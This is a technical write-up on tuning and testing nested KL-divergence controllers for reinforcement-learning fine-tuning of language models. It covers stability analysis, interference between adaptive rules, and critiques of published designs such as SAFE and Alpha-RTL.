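A sudden change in the target immediately changes β through the proportional term. With P at 2 and KL at 0.20, raising the target from 0.20 to 0.30 makes the relative error −0.33 and cuts β by about half in one update. Changing the target gradually avoids this jump. *DynamicVAE* raises its KL target through a mixture of steps and ramps. A derivative term should use changes in measured KL, as in Hollinsworth and colleagues' controller, so that moving the target doesn't trigger it.

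The integral gain K determines how fast a rising KL target the inner loop can follow. KL can keep rising only if β keeps falling, and the integral term keeps lowering β only while KL is below the target. In the KL model, if the target grows by a fraction ρ per update, KL settles at a fraction ρ/(2K) below it. Keeping that gap within 10% requires ρ to be at most 0.2K. With K at 0.02, the target can rise by 0.4% per update, so raising it from 0.20 to 0.30 takes about 100 updates. With K at 0.00125, the highest gain that avoids oscillation under integral control alone at a lag of 100, the same increase takes about 1,600 updates.

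### Switching a loop on without a jump

Suppose β has been constant at 0.08, KL is 0.15 and the target is 0.20. The relative error is −0.25, so a PI controller with P at 2 and an empty sum would immediately cut β to 0.049. Engineers avoid this by choosing the controller's starting value so that its first output equals the current setting:

$$\ln\beta_0 = \ln\beta_{\text{current}} - P e_t$$

The first β is then 0.08, and the integral term gradually lowers it. The same calculation works for the outer rule, whose first output should equal the current target, and for returning to automatic control after someone has set β by hand.

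Hollinsworth and colleagues hold β at 0.05, their minimum, for the first batch because the controller has no history yet. KL is near zero at the start of a run, so the controller also outputs the minimum when it takes over, and β doesn't jump. *DynamicVAE* starts β at 100 or more to keep KL near zero early in training, which fine-tuning doesn't need.

Resuming from a checkpoint also switches both loops on again, so the checkpoint should include β, the target, both running sums, the last KL reading and the moving average. If the code restores only the weights and β, the controller restarts its running sum from zero and β jumps.

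## Preventing interference between adaptive parts

A team tunes each loop with everything else fixed, but in a real run β, the target, the learning rate and the reward scale may all change at once. Loops that are stable at every fixed combination of settings can still be unstable while the settings are changing.

### Stable when frozen, unstable in motion

Lawrence Markus and Hidehiko Yamabe published the best-known example in 1960. It has two variables and the rule x′ = A(t)x, where A(t) is the following matrix, turned clockwise by one radian per unit of time:

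$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the system is frozen at any moment, its eigenvalues are $(-1 \pm i\sqrt{7})/4$. Their real parts are negative, so every solution of the frozen system spirals in to zero. But the time-varying system has a solution that grows like $e^{t/2}$.

Josić and Rosenbaum give a geometric explanation in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*. In the frozen system, a point on the horizontal axis first moves outward while turning clockwise, which soon takes it to a region where the flow carries it inward. If the whole flow pattern turns clockwise at the same speed as the point, the point never leaves the region where the flow carries it outward.

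By their formula, this system is unstable when the pattern turns at between 0.29 and 1.71 radians per unit of time. The point decays if the pattern turns more slowly, and the directions average out if it turns faster. A learning rate that decays over 2,000 updates changes slowly compared with a KL loop that completes a cycle in 141 updates, so frozen-setting analysis should be fairly reliable there. It is least reliable when a setting changes about as fast as the loop oscillates.

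Control engineers met a related problem with adaptive controllers, in which a second rule adjusts the gains during operation. By 1980 several of these designs had stability proofs, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the order of the plant's dynamics exactly. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) showed how these controllers can fail when that assumption is wrong. In a typical design, the gain changes at a rate equal to a measured signal times the error. If a disturbance puts the same sine wave into both, their product contains $\sin^2$, which averages one half instead of zero. The gain then keeps growing, although neither signal does, until it excites fast dynamics that the model left out. A constant disturbance can have the same effect. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not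 confidently use any of the algorithms they studied.

That verdict was too broad. Anderson, in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory*, lists the example among failures that later work explained, and describes it as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control. But slowing the adaptation does not fully solve the problem, because slow adaptation has its own instability, which small unmodelled time constants can cause (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985).

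A nested KL controller could reproduce the Rohrs problem if its outer rule estimated the slope of reward against drift by multiplying changes in the two. When both measurements come from the same batch, they share sampling noise, so the product has a nonzero average even where the true slope is zero, and the target keeps moving. Taking the measurements from separate batches would avoid this.

### A mismatch that pumps the loop

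Baelde found a version of the problem specific to a policy and its multiplier. The motivating case is an advertising system that must spend a fixed budget over a day. Raising a bid by the same amount buys a different number of ad views at 3 a.m. than at 9 p.m., so the policy's effect on spending varies in a daily cycle.

The policy and the multiplier usually use different measures of spending. The policy update needs a differentiable estimate, such as a critic trained on recent data. The multiplier update only depends on whether spending is over the limit, so the code uses the raw total. The total follows the daily cycle immediately, while the critic lags behind the cycle or averages over it.

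Let θ and λ be the deviations of the policy and the multiplier from their resting values, η and α their step sizes, and $a$ the curvature of the reward. Let $c_\theta$ be the policy's effect on the constraint according to the critic, and $c_\lambda$ the same effect according to the raw measurement. In continuous time,

$$\dot\theta = -\eta(a\theta + c_\theta \lambda) \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha\, c_\lambda\, \theta$$

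The energy $V = \alpha\theta^2 + \eta\lambda^2$ then changes at the rate

$$\dot V = -2\eta\alpha a\,\theta^2 + 2\eta\alpha\,(c_\lambda - c_\theta)\,\theta\lambda$$

If the two effects are equal, the last term vanishes and the energy can only fall, however strongly or quickly they vary together. If they differ, the sign of the last term depends on θλ. Because θ and λ oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, θλ changes sign every quarter cycle, and the effect of a constant mismatch roughly cancels out. But a mismatch that reverses in step with θλ adds energy in every quarter cycle. This effect, called parametric resonance, requires the mismatch to complete two cycles for each cycle of the loop, like a child on a swing who stands up and crouches twice per swing.

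The two conditions from the section on oscillation still apply. With a constant effect $c$, the loop is stable if $\alpha c^2 < a$, and it oscillates if $\alpha/\eta > a^2/4c^2$. A loop that doesn't oscillate has no swing to pump. For one that does, suppose that the two effects vary by fractions $\varepsilon_\theta$ and $\varepsilon_\lambda$ at twice the natural frequency. Baelde shows that the swings grow when

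$$|\varepsilon_\lambda - \varepsilon_\theta| > 4\zeta \qquad \zeta \approx \frac{a}{2c}\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\alpha}}$$

where ζ is the damping ratio, the loop's decay rate divided by its natural frequency. Making the multiplier 100 times faster relative to the policy lowers the tolerable mismatch by a factor of about ten.

The worked example has a policy step of 0.001, a multiplier step of 0.1, and $a$ and $c$ equal to 1. It meets the stability condition easily, since 0.1 is below 1, and it oscillates, since the ratio of 100 is far above 0.25. One natural cycle takes about 630 updates, so the dangerous variation has a period of about 315. The damping ratio is 0.045, which includes a small correction to the formula above, and the threshold is therefore 0.18. These are the growth rates that Baelde computed, converted to doubling and halving times:

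| Variation in the policy's estimate | Variation in the multiplier's measurement | Swings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Halve every 1,540 updates |
| 0 | 0.15 | Halve every 9,200 |
| 0 | 0.20 | Double every 13,900 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Double every 2,300 |
| 0 | 0.9 | Double every 390 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Halve every 3,100 |

A variation of 20% is harmful if only one side registers it, even though both sides can share a variation of 90% without harm. But just above the threshold, the growth is so slow that a run of a few hundred updates would end before anyone noticed it.

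A critic that follows the cycle with a lag can also produce the mismatch. If the true effect varies by 30% and the critic follows it with a time constant of more than about 38 updates, Baelde's formula for a lagging critic puts this example over the threshold. Irregular variation is less dangerous. The threshold more than tripled when the mismatch covered a band of frequencies 32 times as wide as the loop's decay rate.

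### Tests on a learning agent

Baelde then tested the prediction on soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from a buffer of past experience. In a deliberately simple task, the agent chose one number between 0 and 1, earned a reward for it, and incurred a cost. The cost per unit of action followed a sine wave that the agent couldn't observe. The buffer held 5,000 past steps, covering many cycles, so the policy's cost critic averaged out the wave. The multiplier used the cost of the last ten steps, which followed the wave closely.

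The measure of resonance was how strongly the multiplier swung at half the frequency of the wave. With a 40% variation and a step-size ratio of 100, the plain agent locked into this swing in 29 of 50 runs, ten at each of five wave frequencies. An agent with an added proportional term, which Baelde calls the PID agent, did so in 2 of 50. At the frequency where theory predicts the strongest effect, the plain agent locked in all ten runs at a ratio of 100 and in none at a ratio of 10.

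A third agent had a cost critic that was given the phase of the wave, so both updates reflected the same variation. None of this agent's 75 runs locked, including the 25 that used the settings above.

| Agent, at the frequency with the strongest predicted effect | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plain, no variation in cost | 0.248 |
| Plain | 0.227 |
| PID | 0.232 |
| Shared variation | 0.238 |

The average cost stayed within its limit throughout, so a check on the constraint alone would have missed the problem.

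The low count for PID is less reassuring than it looks because it came from the multiplier's floor at zero, not from the extra damping, as the section on control terms explained. The wave alone forced swings of about 0.77 in a multiplier whose resting value was 0.70. A controller that adjusts ln β and stays well inside its limits would not have this protection. The ten-step average also delayed the multiplier enough to roughly halve the damping ratio, from 0.063 to 0.034.

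### One shared estimate and its cost

Baelde's main remedy is to give both updates the same estimate, most simply by feeding the critic's value to the multiplier in place of the raw measurement. This removes the pumping without changing any step size, but it also passes the critic's bias to the multiplier. If the critic's estimate is 0.05 too low, the controller will hold the true cost 0.05 above the limit. A team can measure that offset against the raw total and shift the target to correct it.

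If the two signals must stay separate, perhaps because an auditor requires the raw figure, moving the multiplier's step size closer to the policy's raises the threshold. But the multiplier then adjusts more slowly when the constraint changes.

The theory covers a linear model near a point where the constraint is active, with a single number representing the policy's curvature. The agent faced one-step decisions and used plain gradient descent, not Adam. Nobody has shown this resonance in a language model, and Baelde's constraint was on a cost, not KL divergence.

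### What this implies for KL control

The following estimates are inferred from the KL model in earlier sections. With a gain of 0.1 and a policy lag of 100 updates, the 2019 rule has a damping ratio of about 0.09. To amplify its oscillation, the mismatch would have to reach about 36% and vary with a period of about 70 updates. The PI settings with P at 2 and K at 0.031 don't oscillate, so there would be no oscillation to amplify.

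Using k2 in the loss and k1 in the controller does not create this kind of mismatch if both formulas use the same samples and reference, because they then track the same drift. A constant difference between them changes the loop's gain or the drift at which it settles, but it doesn't pump energy into the loop. The risk comes from differences that vary over time. If the loss averages KL per token and the controller uses KL per response, the difference between them varies with response length. If the loss is computed on stale samples and the controller measures fresh ones, the difference varies when the prompts change in a regular cycle, such as when a data loader repeats the same order of easy and hard batches.

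Even then, resonance would probably not be the first symptom. If response length swung by 36%, the controller's reading would also swing by 36%, and β would follow it directly. In practice, it helps to use the same samples, reference, length convention and sampling corrections in both places, to choose the formula that best suits each place, and to shuffle the data.

### Adaptive entropy bonuses

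Many runs add a bonus for entropy to keep outputs varied, and an adaptive rule may raise its coefficient $w$ when entropy falls below a target. With both terms present, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+w)}\; e^{r(y)/(\beta+w)}$$

Raising $w$ weakens the reward's influence, as raising β does, and also flattens the reference. The KL controller and the entropy rule adjust overlapping parts of the same sum.

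In the two-answer model, KL and entropy overlap completely because the reference is 50/50, which makes KL equal to 0.693 minus the entropy. A KL target of 0.19 requires the policy to choose A 80% of the time, while an entropy target of 0.60 requires about 71%. At 75%, both KL and entropy are below target, so the KL controller reduces β and the entropy rule raises $w$. These changes largely cancel, so the policy stays roughly where it is while both coefficients keep moving. Once β reaches its floor, it can no longer offset the increases in $w$, and the entropy rule moves the policy toward the entropy target.

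A language model's reference policy isn't uniform, so the two targets conflict less completely. The effect of entropy on KL can even reverse. If the reference is confident, flattening the policy moves it away from the reference and raises KL. The controller then raises β, which works against the entropy bonus.

The simplest protection is to make the entropy rule a safety limit that normally stays inactive. The team first runs the KL controller alone, notes the entropy at the chosen drift, and sets the entropy floor clearly below that value. The rule also needs an upper limit. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) describes five versions of a search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first, exploded in the next two, and went through a damped oscillation in the fifth.

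### Learning rates that depend on KL

Some training code lowers the learning rate when a single update moves the policy too far. This rule is based on the KL divergence between the policy before and after each update, while the KL controller responds to the policy's drift from the reference model. The two mechanisms can still affect each other.

Suppose drift is above target. The controller raises β, which makes the penalty's gradient larger, and each update moves the policy further. In response, the learning-rate rule cuts the learning rate. The policy then takes longer to return to the target, and the controller keeps raising β in the meantime.

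In the KL model, cutting the learning rate to a quarter raises the lag from 100 updates to 400. Under the 2019 rule, each peak is then 75% as high as the previous one instead of 57%, and the swings take four times as long to die out. PI settings that just avoided oscillation at a lag of 100 would have four times too much integral gain at a lag of 400.

Stooke and colleagues divided the objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier could not produce an oversized step. This correction depends only on λ, so it adds no second feedback signal. They applied it to every agent, including the baselines, so their results don't show how much it helped. It would do little in fine-tuning, because β is often below 0.3 and Adam largely cancels any lasting change in the scale of the loss. A better choice is to set the learning rate on a schedule and keep a hard limit on step size for emergencies. If a team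 does want an adaptive learning rate, it can scale K in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps both Kτ and the number of swings before the loop settles constant.

### Reward normalization

A normalizer divides rewards by their recent standard deviation, so the β needed for a given drift changes in proportion to the rewards' new scale. If a checker awards 1 or 0 and the success rate rises from 50% to 99%, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the normalized reward becomes five times as strong. The controller must then raise β fivefold to hold the same drift, which takes 81 updates at the 2019 rule's maximum rate of 2% per update.

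The normalizer can also remove the equilibrium. In the two-answer model, suppose the code divides the reward by its standard deviation under the current policy, as GRPO does within each group. As the policy chooses A more often, the standard deviation shrinks, so the normalized reward grows and pushes the policy further towards A. At a β of 1.6, the policy still settles, choosing A 86% of the time with a drift of 0.28 nats. At 1.5, there is no equilibrium, and the policy shifts towards A until it chooses nothing else. No constant β can hold the drift steady at any value above 0.41 nats.

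Feedback can hold such a policy in place, but only if the controller has a proportional term strong enough to outweigh the runaway. A controller that only accumulates errors fails at any gain. This is a toy calculation with one prompt, and the effect is weaker in a real batch, which mixes prompts at many success rates. The result is still a reason to use PI control with GRPO, or to divide by a constant measured on the reference model, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

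Stooke and colleagues point out that the balance between reward and cost can change considerably within a run. They suggest that running normalization might correct for this, but they tested only their own gradient-based scaling.

### Reference resets

Resetting the reference model means replacing it with a recent copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that, during unusually long training runs for reasoning models, the KL term gradually came to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. The team periodically reset the reference model and restarted the optimizer, which allowed training to continue.

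Theoretical work supports the use of resets. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how many samples a model needs, on average, to produce a best answer. It constructs a case in which the base model needs at most six samples, but ordinary policy-gradient training makes the best answer exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and training stalls. Penalizing divergence from the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit the final improvement is also too weak to keep the best answer from becoming rare early in training. Resets allow a strong penalty throughout, since each stage only has to improve the policy a little. The proofs cover simplified versions of PPO, GRPO and the method behind the Kimi models.

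A KL controller undermines this arrangement. A reset sends measured KL to zero, so the controller cuts β just when, according to the theory, the penalty should be strong. Each reset therefore repeats the start-up overshoot simulated earlier, and restarting Adam can make it worse.

A fixed KL target also stops limiting total drift. With normally distributed rewards and a constant β, each stage raises the mean reward by the same amount, and KL from the original model grows with the square of the number of stages. After four stages with a target of 0.2 nats, the model is 3.2 nats from the original.

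Raising the target on a fixed reference can permit the same total drift as resetting the reference, but may not give the same model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with a schedule that keeps the original reference and divides β by the stage number. Both have the same optimal policy at every stage if each stage converges. The schedule clearly beat a fixed β but did not match resets. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy close to a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

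A team that wants both resets and a controller should treat each reset as a new start:

- Keep β at its value from before the reset until KL is near the target again. At a lag of 100 updates, KL takes about 160 updates to come within 20% of it. If resets come more often than that, the controller never gets to act, and a constant β is simpler.
- Restart the KL average from the first new reading, and set the controller's starting value so that β doesn't jump when control resumes.
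- Pause the outer rule. With external reset feedback, a KL reading of zero would drag the target down.
- Keep a copy of the original model and log KL from it as well. Any limit on total drift has to use that figure.

### Listing what each rule reads and moves

Most of these conflicts are visible on paper before a run starts. A typical list looks like this:

| Rule | Reads | Moves | Also disturbs |
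|---|---|---|---|
| KL controller | Drift from the reference | β | Entropy, size of each update |
| Outer rule | Evaluation score | KL target | β, through the controller |
| Entropy rule | Entropy | Entropy coefficient | Drift |
| Learning-rate rule | KL per update | Learning rate | Policy lag |
| Reward normalizer | Spread of rewards | Reward scale | The β needed for a given drift |
| Reference reset | Update count | Reference model | Every KL reading |

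1. Write down everything that changes during the run apart from the weights, including schedules and the library's defaults. Normalizers and moving averages are easy to forget because nobody thinks of them as controllers.

2. For each signal, record the formula, the samples, the reference, the length convention and the amount of averaging. Two entries that both say "KL" may turn out to be different quantities.

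3. Look for two rules that move the same quantity, or that move different quantities with the same effect. Give one of them the job and turn the other into a limit.

4. Follow each chain of effects until it returns to its start, and note whether it opposes the original change or adds to it. The reward normalizer's chain adds to it: more drift reduces the spread of rewards, which strengthens the reward and causes more drift.

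5. Estimate how many updates each rule takes to respond. Pairs within a factor of about four of each other need joint tuning, or one of them has to slow down.

6. For any pair still in doubt, measure the overlap. Branch from a checkpoint, change one coefficient at a time and record both signals. Suppose that raising β by 10% lowers KL by 20% and raises entropy by 0.02, and that raising the entropy coefficient by 10% lowers KL by 8% and raises entropy by 0.03. Multiply the two cross effects, divide by the product of the two direct effects, and the result is (8 × 0.02)/(20 × 0.03), or 0.27. With the entropy rule holding entropy fixed, β keeps only 73% of its effect on KL. That is manageable. A result near 1 means that the two coefficients do almost the same thing, and a result above 1 means that β's effect on KL changes sign once the entropy rule is on.

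## Diagnosing and testing a nested controller

A check on paper can miss some conflicts between loops, which then appear only in the training log. Different faults can produce the same pattern in the log, so each row of this table includes a test to confirm the likely cause. Most tests resume the run from a saved checkpoint with one change.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| KL and β both swing, and β peaks a quarter of a cycle after KL | The inner loop only accumulates errors and has too little damping | Hold β constant; the swings should die out |
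| β stays at a limit while KL is off target | The limit is too tight, or the penalty doesn't reach the gradient | Move the limit threefold; if KL doesn't respond, suspect the gradient |
| The target and KL swing together | The outer loop moves before the inner loop has settled | Hold the target constant and leave the inner loop on |
| KL rises while β falls | Normal if KL is below target; otherwise the controller is using a wrong or outdated reading | Recompute KL on fresh, untruncated samples and compare |
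| Entropy falls, then reward collapses | The policy has narrowed to a few responses | Read samples from before the collapse and score them with a separate evaluator |
| KL rises and reward falls while β hardly changes | The updates are too large or too noisy | Halve the learning rate |

If a branch holds β constant, the value should be β's average on a log scale over one full cycle, because freezing it at a peak would push KL down and make the test look successful. The branch also has to run for at least one more cycle, which is 141 updates for the 2019 rule at a policy lag of 100.

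The quarter-cycle lag appears only when the controller does nothing but accumulate errors. With a PI controller with P at 2 and K at 0.02, β would trail KL by about 5 updates instead of 35 on the same 141-update cycle. So when the proportional term is strong, the controller may still be causing the oscillation even if β and KL swing almost in step.

If the target is swinging too, the first test is to freeze it. Any swings that continue must come from the inner loop or from outside both loops, and freezing β as well shows which.

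Large swings can occur without a controller. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), entropy in a run with a constant entropy bonus was steady at first but fluctuated sharply after step 200. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example of the last row of the table. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model at an aggressive learning rate with a constant KL coefficient, using two methods that divide each response's reward among its tokens. KL kept rising while reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. With one method, KL began to spike around step 450.

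A change in entropy should trigger an alarm only when there is a second sign of trouble, such as repetitive samples or a falling score from a separate evaluator. Low entropy can accompany better performance. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a method that raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score by 6.66 points while entropy mostly stayed below the baseline's. Entropy can also rise in a bad run. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, the entropy bonus shrank in stable runs and grew in runs that over-optimized the reward.

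### How SAFE sets its tolerance

SAFE, the closest published case to a nested drift controller, sets its KL tolerance from the rate at which reward improves. Let $m_t$ be the reward smoothed with a decay of 0.95. The error is the latest change in that average, minus a desired gain of 0.001 per update, and a PID formula turns it into a tolerance $T_t$:

$$e_t = m_t - m_{t-1} - 0.001$$

$$T_t = \mathrm{clip}\big((T_0 + u_t)\,\phi_t,\ 0.1,\ 0.6\big)$$

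Here $T_0$ is a base tolerance, and the PID output $u_t$ adds up three terms: $K_P$ times the error, $K_I$ times the running sum of errors $I_t$, and $K_D$ times the latest change in the error. The code keeps $I_t$ between −1 and 1. The multiplier $\phi_t$ comes from a phase detector that compares the mean reward of the last 50 updates with that of the 50 before:

| Phase | Condition | Multiplier |
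|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Fewer than 50 updates so far | 1.5 |
| Climbing | Mean reward has risen by more than 0.01 | 1.2 |
| Converged | Not climbing, mean above 0.7, standard deviation below 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Plateau | Anything else | 0.8 |

An entropy gate scales the squared penalty on KL above the tolerance. With entropy H and an entropy floor of 2.0, the gate is

$$g_t = \max\!\left(0.5,\ \frac{2.0}{H + 0.1}\right)$$

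So the penalty nearly doubles at an entropy of 1 and halves once entropy is above 3.9.

### The published run

Maity designed these rules to prevent a collapse like the one in an earlier run, which used SAFE's value estimator with an ordinary KL penalty. (The estimator combines two critics and leans towards the lower of their predictions.) In that run's log, shown in the first section, KL rose to 2.89 nats and reward fell by 42% between steps 1400 and 1550. The PPO baseline in the main comparison is a different run.

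For that comparison, Maity trained Qwen2.5-3B for 2,000 updates on 5,000 prompts from a public set of human-preference conversations. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. Training updated only small adapter matrices, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16. The last column below shows an earlier variant that penalizes only positive KL readings, apparently without the PID tolerance.

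| Measure | PPO | SAFE | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.689 | 0.725 | 0.672 |
| Reward over the last 50 updates | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.714 |
| Peak reward | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.747 |
| Reward crashes (drops of over 20%) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Value-loss spikes (above 0.1) | 28 | 435 | 1,256 |
| Short-term variation in KL | 0.526 | 0.306 | 0.294 |

SAFE's average reward was 5% higher than PPO's, but their final rewards differed by 0.003 and their peak rewards were the same. The advantage therefore came from steadier reward during training. SAFE's critic was less stable, with value loss spiking on 22% of updates, compared with 1.4% for PPO.

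KL varied less from update to update under SAFE than under PPO. It varied slightly less still under the one-sided variant, which crashed twice, so lower KL variation can't explain why SAFE avoided crashes. If the variant had no PID rule, that rule can't explain the lower variation either.

The absence of crashes is also weak evidence. If crashes occur at random and average two per run, about 14% of runs will have none.

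Maity's significance test makes the reward difference look far more certain, with a t-value of 18.9 and a p-value below $10^{-75}$. The printed means and standard deviations give that t-value only if each of the 2,000 updates in a run counts as an independent observation. Consecutive updates use almost the same policy, so they are far from independent. If only one update in a hundred counted as independent, t would be 1.9. Even a corrected test on one run per method couldn't show how much the result depends on the random seed, and Maity reports no spread across seeds.

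One table gives SAFE a mean KL of 0.173 and another gives −0.053, although the reward figures agree. The reported p-value of 0.10 for the difference in KL fits 0.173. With −0.053, the same test would give a t-value of about 7, which is far too large for that p-value.

If −0.053 is right, the KL readings were faulty. The same table reports that KL changed by −1.30 from early to late in training. If that is the difference between the first and last thirds of the run, KL must have averaged −0.49 or lower in at least one third. Noise alone would not pull an average that far below zero over more than 600 updates. The penalty is zero whenever smoothed KL is below the tolerance, which is never less than 0.1, so the faulty readings may have switched off the penalty for long stretches of the run.

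### Testing the design on paper

SAFE's outer loop is slower than its inner loop only because of smoothing. The outer loop's reward average takes about 20 updates to cover 63% of a change, and the inner loop's KL average takes about 10. This ratio of two is below the lowest industrial recommendation in the section on tuning order, and it doesn't include the time the policy needs to respond.

A more basic concern is that the feedback is positive. Faster reward growth loosens the tolerance, which lets the policy drift further, which usually raises the training reward again. Only the upper limit of 0.6 stops this loop. The loop makes the rule vulnerable to a flawed reward model, as described earlier, though the rule responds appropriately in a crash, when falling reward tightens the tolerance.

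The desired reward gain of 0.001 per update is too high to achieve. It would add up to 2.0 over 2,000 updates, but reward never exceeded 0.748. SAFE's average reward rose from 0.711 in the first third of training to 0.731 in the last third. That is a gain of about 0.000015 per update, a sixty-sixth of the desired rate.

The consequence follows from adding up the errors. The changes in smoothed reward collapse into a single difference:

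$$I_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} e_k = m_t - m_0 - 0.001\,t$$

The integral term is thus the total gain in reward minus an amount that grows linearly. If it were calculated once per update, it would reach its lower limit of −1 after $1{,}000\,(1 + m_t - m_0)$ updates, or between 1,000 and 1,750 depending on the starting reward. The code calculates it on every optimization pass, so with four passes per batch it would reach the limit in 250 to 440 updates. After that, the sum can recover only while smoothed reward rises faster than 0.001 per update, so the integral term amounts to a constant reduction in the tolerance for the rest of the run.

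How large a reduction depends on $K_I$, which Maity doesn't publish. The other two gains are missing as well, so nobody can calculate the loop's damping. (*Pixelis*, whatever its faults, prints every gain and limit, and even advises retuning $K_p$ first, then $K_d$, then $K_i$ for other model sizes.)

The proportional term probably had very little effect on the tolerance. Once reward has levelled off, the error is about −0.001, and noise in SAFE's reward adds roughly 0.0006 in either direction. A gain of 1 would change the tolerance by about 0.001 nats. Changing it by 0.1 nats would take a gain of about 100, and at that gain the noise alone would change it by about 0.06 nats in either direction. Unless the gains were very large, most of the change in tolerance came from the phase multipliers.

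Those multipliers also counteract the PID rule. The detector reports climbing when mean reward rises by more than 0.01 between successive 50-update windows, or 0.0002 per update. The PID rule treats any rise slower than 0.001 per update as a shortfall. Between these two rates, the phase rule loosens the tolerance while the PID rule tightens it in response to the same reward.

The entropy gate's main job is to strengthen the penalty, but in this run it only weakened it. Maity reports that entropy stayed above the floor of 2.0 throughout, and above that floor the gate multiplies the penalty by less than 0.96. The gate also can't respond to an entropy collapse while KL is within tolerance, because the penalty it multiplies is then zero.

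SAFE's wide tolerance, one-sided squared penalty and cautious critic could well prevent crashes without the outer loop, so none of this shows that SAFE fails. But SAFE also differs from plain PPO in its critic, value loss and slowly updated target critics, and Maity did not remove each part separately to measure its effect. Maity acknowledges this gap, and also that SAFE has more than eight hand-tuned settings and was tested with only one model size, dataset and reward model. The paper lists a per-step KL limit among the stabilizers in the set-up, although another passage describes that code as present but inactive.

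### A second nested design

*Alpha-RTL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) nests two rules differently. It fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on one circuit at a time, rewarding smaller and faster designs. For each group of eight sampled designs, the inner rule weights each design by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward, and searches for the β at which the weights' KL divergence from equal weighting matches a set budget. An outer rule adjusts that budget once per step using four smoothed signals, including the policy's drift from the reference model.

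The budget here limits how unevenly the update treats the eight designs, not how far the policy has moved, and β multiplies the reward instead of the penalty. The structure is still instructive because the search finds β within the same step, so the outer rule never has to wait for the inner loop to settle. However, the policy still takes time to respond to the new weights.

With one random seed, the adaptive budget reached a best reward of 25.7, compared with 19.4 for a fixed budget. Over four seeds, its average advantage shrank to 0.67 (p = 0.51). Results varied less with the adaptive budget, with a standard deviation of 0.56 against 1.48, but four runs per method are too few to establish that difference with the usual F-test.

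A second experiment used another circuit, with one run per method. The adaptive run reached 12.6, while the fixed one levelled off at 9.9. The logs showed that the controller did not cause this difference, because the adaptive run broke through at around step 30 and both runs used the same budget until about step 50. Random variation in sampling had separated them before the controller made its first change. Every test of a controller should include this check, which requires only a plot of the target with the step of the breakthrough marked.

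### A fair comparison

A test of nested control needs at least three arms, and a fourth is worth adding:

| Arm | β | KL target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | Constant, at four values | None |
| Inner loop only | Adjusted by the controller | Constant, at three values |
| Both loops | Adjusted by the controller | Adjusted by the outer rule |
| Replay | Adjusted by the controller | Copied from a nested run with another seed |

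The replay arm tests whether the outer rule benefits from live feedback. If a target path recorded in one run works equally well in another, the rule has found a good schedule, and live feedback adds nothing. In *FSPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on a controller that adjusts several training settings at once, including the KL coefficient. Accuracy on held-out tasks was 66.1% with live measurements, 64.4% when the measurements arrived one interval late, and 62.8% when they stayed frozen at their initial values. In a simulated version of the task, shuffling the measurements between similar cases hurt performance more than freezing them.

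Their main comparison is also a good model for the rest of the test. Twelve methods trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds each and the same limits on tokens, optimizer steps and GPU time. The team chose thresholds on separate seeds and counted the resources used to develop each controller as well as to run it. A simple adaptive-KL rule scored 61.9%, against 60.1% for the best constant settings. But the methods were limited to a short catalog of preset bundles, with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, so the constant baseline was probably weaker than a properly tuned β.

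All arms should run on the same code, with a loop switched off by setting its gain to zero. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that minor implementation details can change how entropy behaves during training, and two codebases will differ in many of them. Other new parts of a method, such as SAFE's critic, belong in every arm or in a separate comparison. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* separates the effects of two changes by testing all four combinations. Removing the KL penalty alone raised the average score by 0.4 points, whereas the new method raised it by 6.66 with the penalty and 5.38 without.

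The baseline should also have a problem that the controller could fix. *LoGRA* (2026) compared limits on the predicted KL of each update, with two seeds per setting. Accuracy late in training was 70.3% with no KL limit, 71.0% with a tight limit and 63.4% with a limit ten times looser. Training was already stable without a limit, so even a perfect controller could have improved it only slightly, while a badly chosen limit lowered accuracy by about seven points.

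### Matching drift and judging quality

Two policies at different distances from the reference are hard to compare, because more drift usually increases training reward. Late in training, the method of Chen and colleagues had a mean KL of 0.0084, compared with 0.0052 for their standard baseline. This 60% greater drift may by itself account for some of the method's higher reward.

To match the arms, the experimenter can set the inner-only arm's target to the KL at which the nested runs settle, say 0.30 nats. No single β will produce the same KL in every seed, so a plot of quality against final KL for the fixed-β runs is needed to estimate their quality at 0.30 nats. This comparison shows whether quality at that KL depends on how a run reaches it.

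Comparing the nested arm with a constant target of 0.30 doesn't measure the benefit of finding that value, so the nested arm also needs comparing with the best constant target. If a constant target of 0.20 does just as well and took three runs to find, the outer loop has saved at most two runs, which can still be worthwhile if the model is expensive to train.

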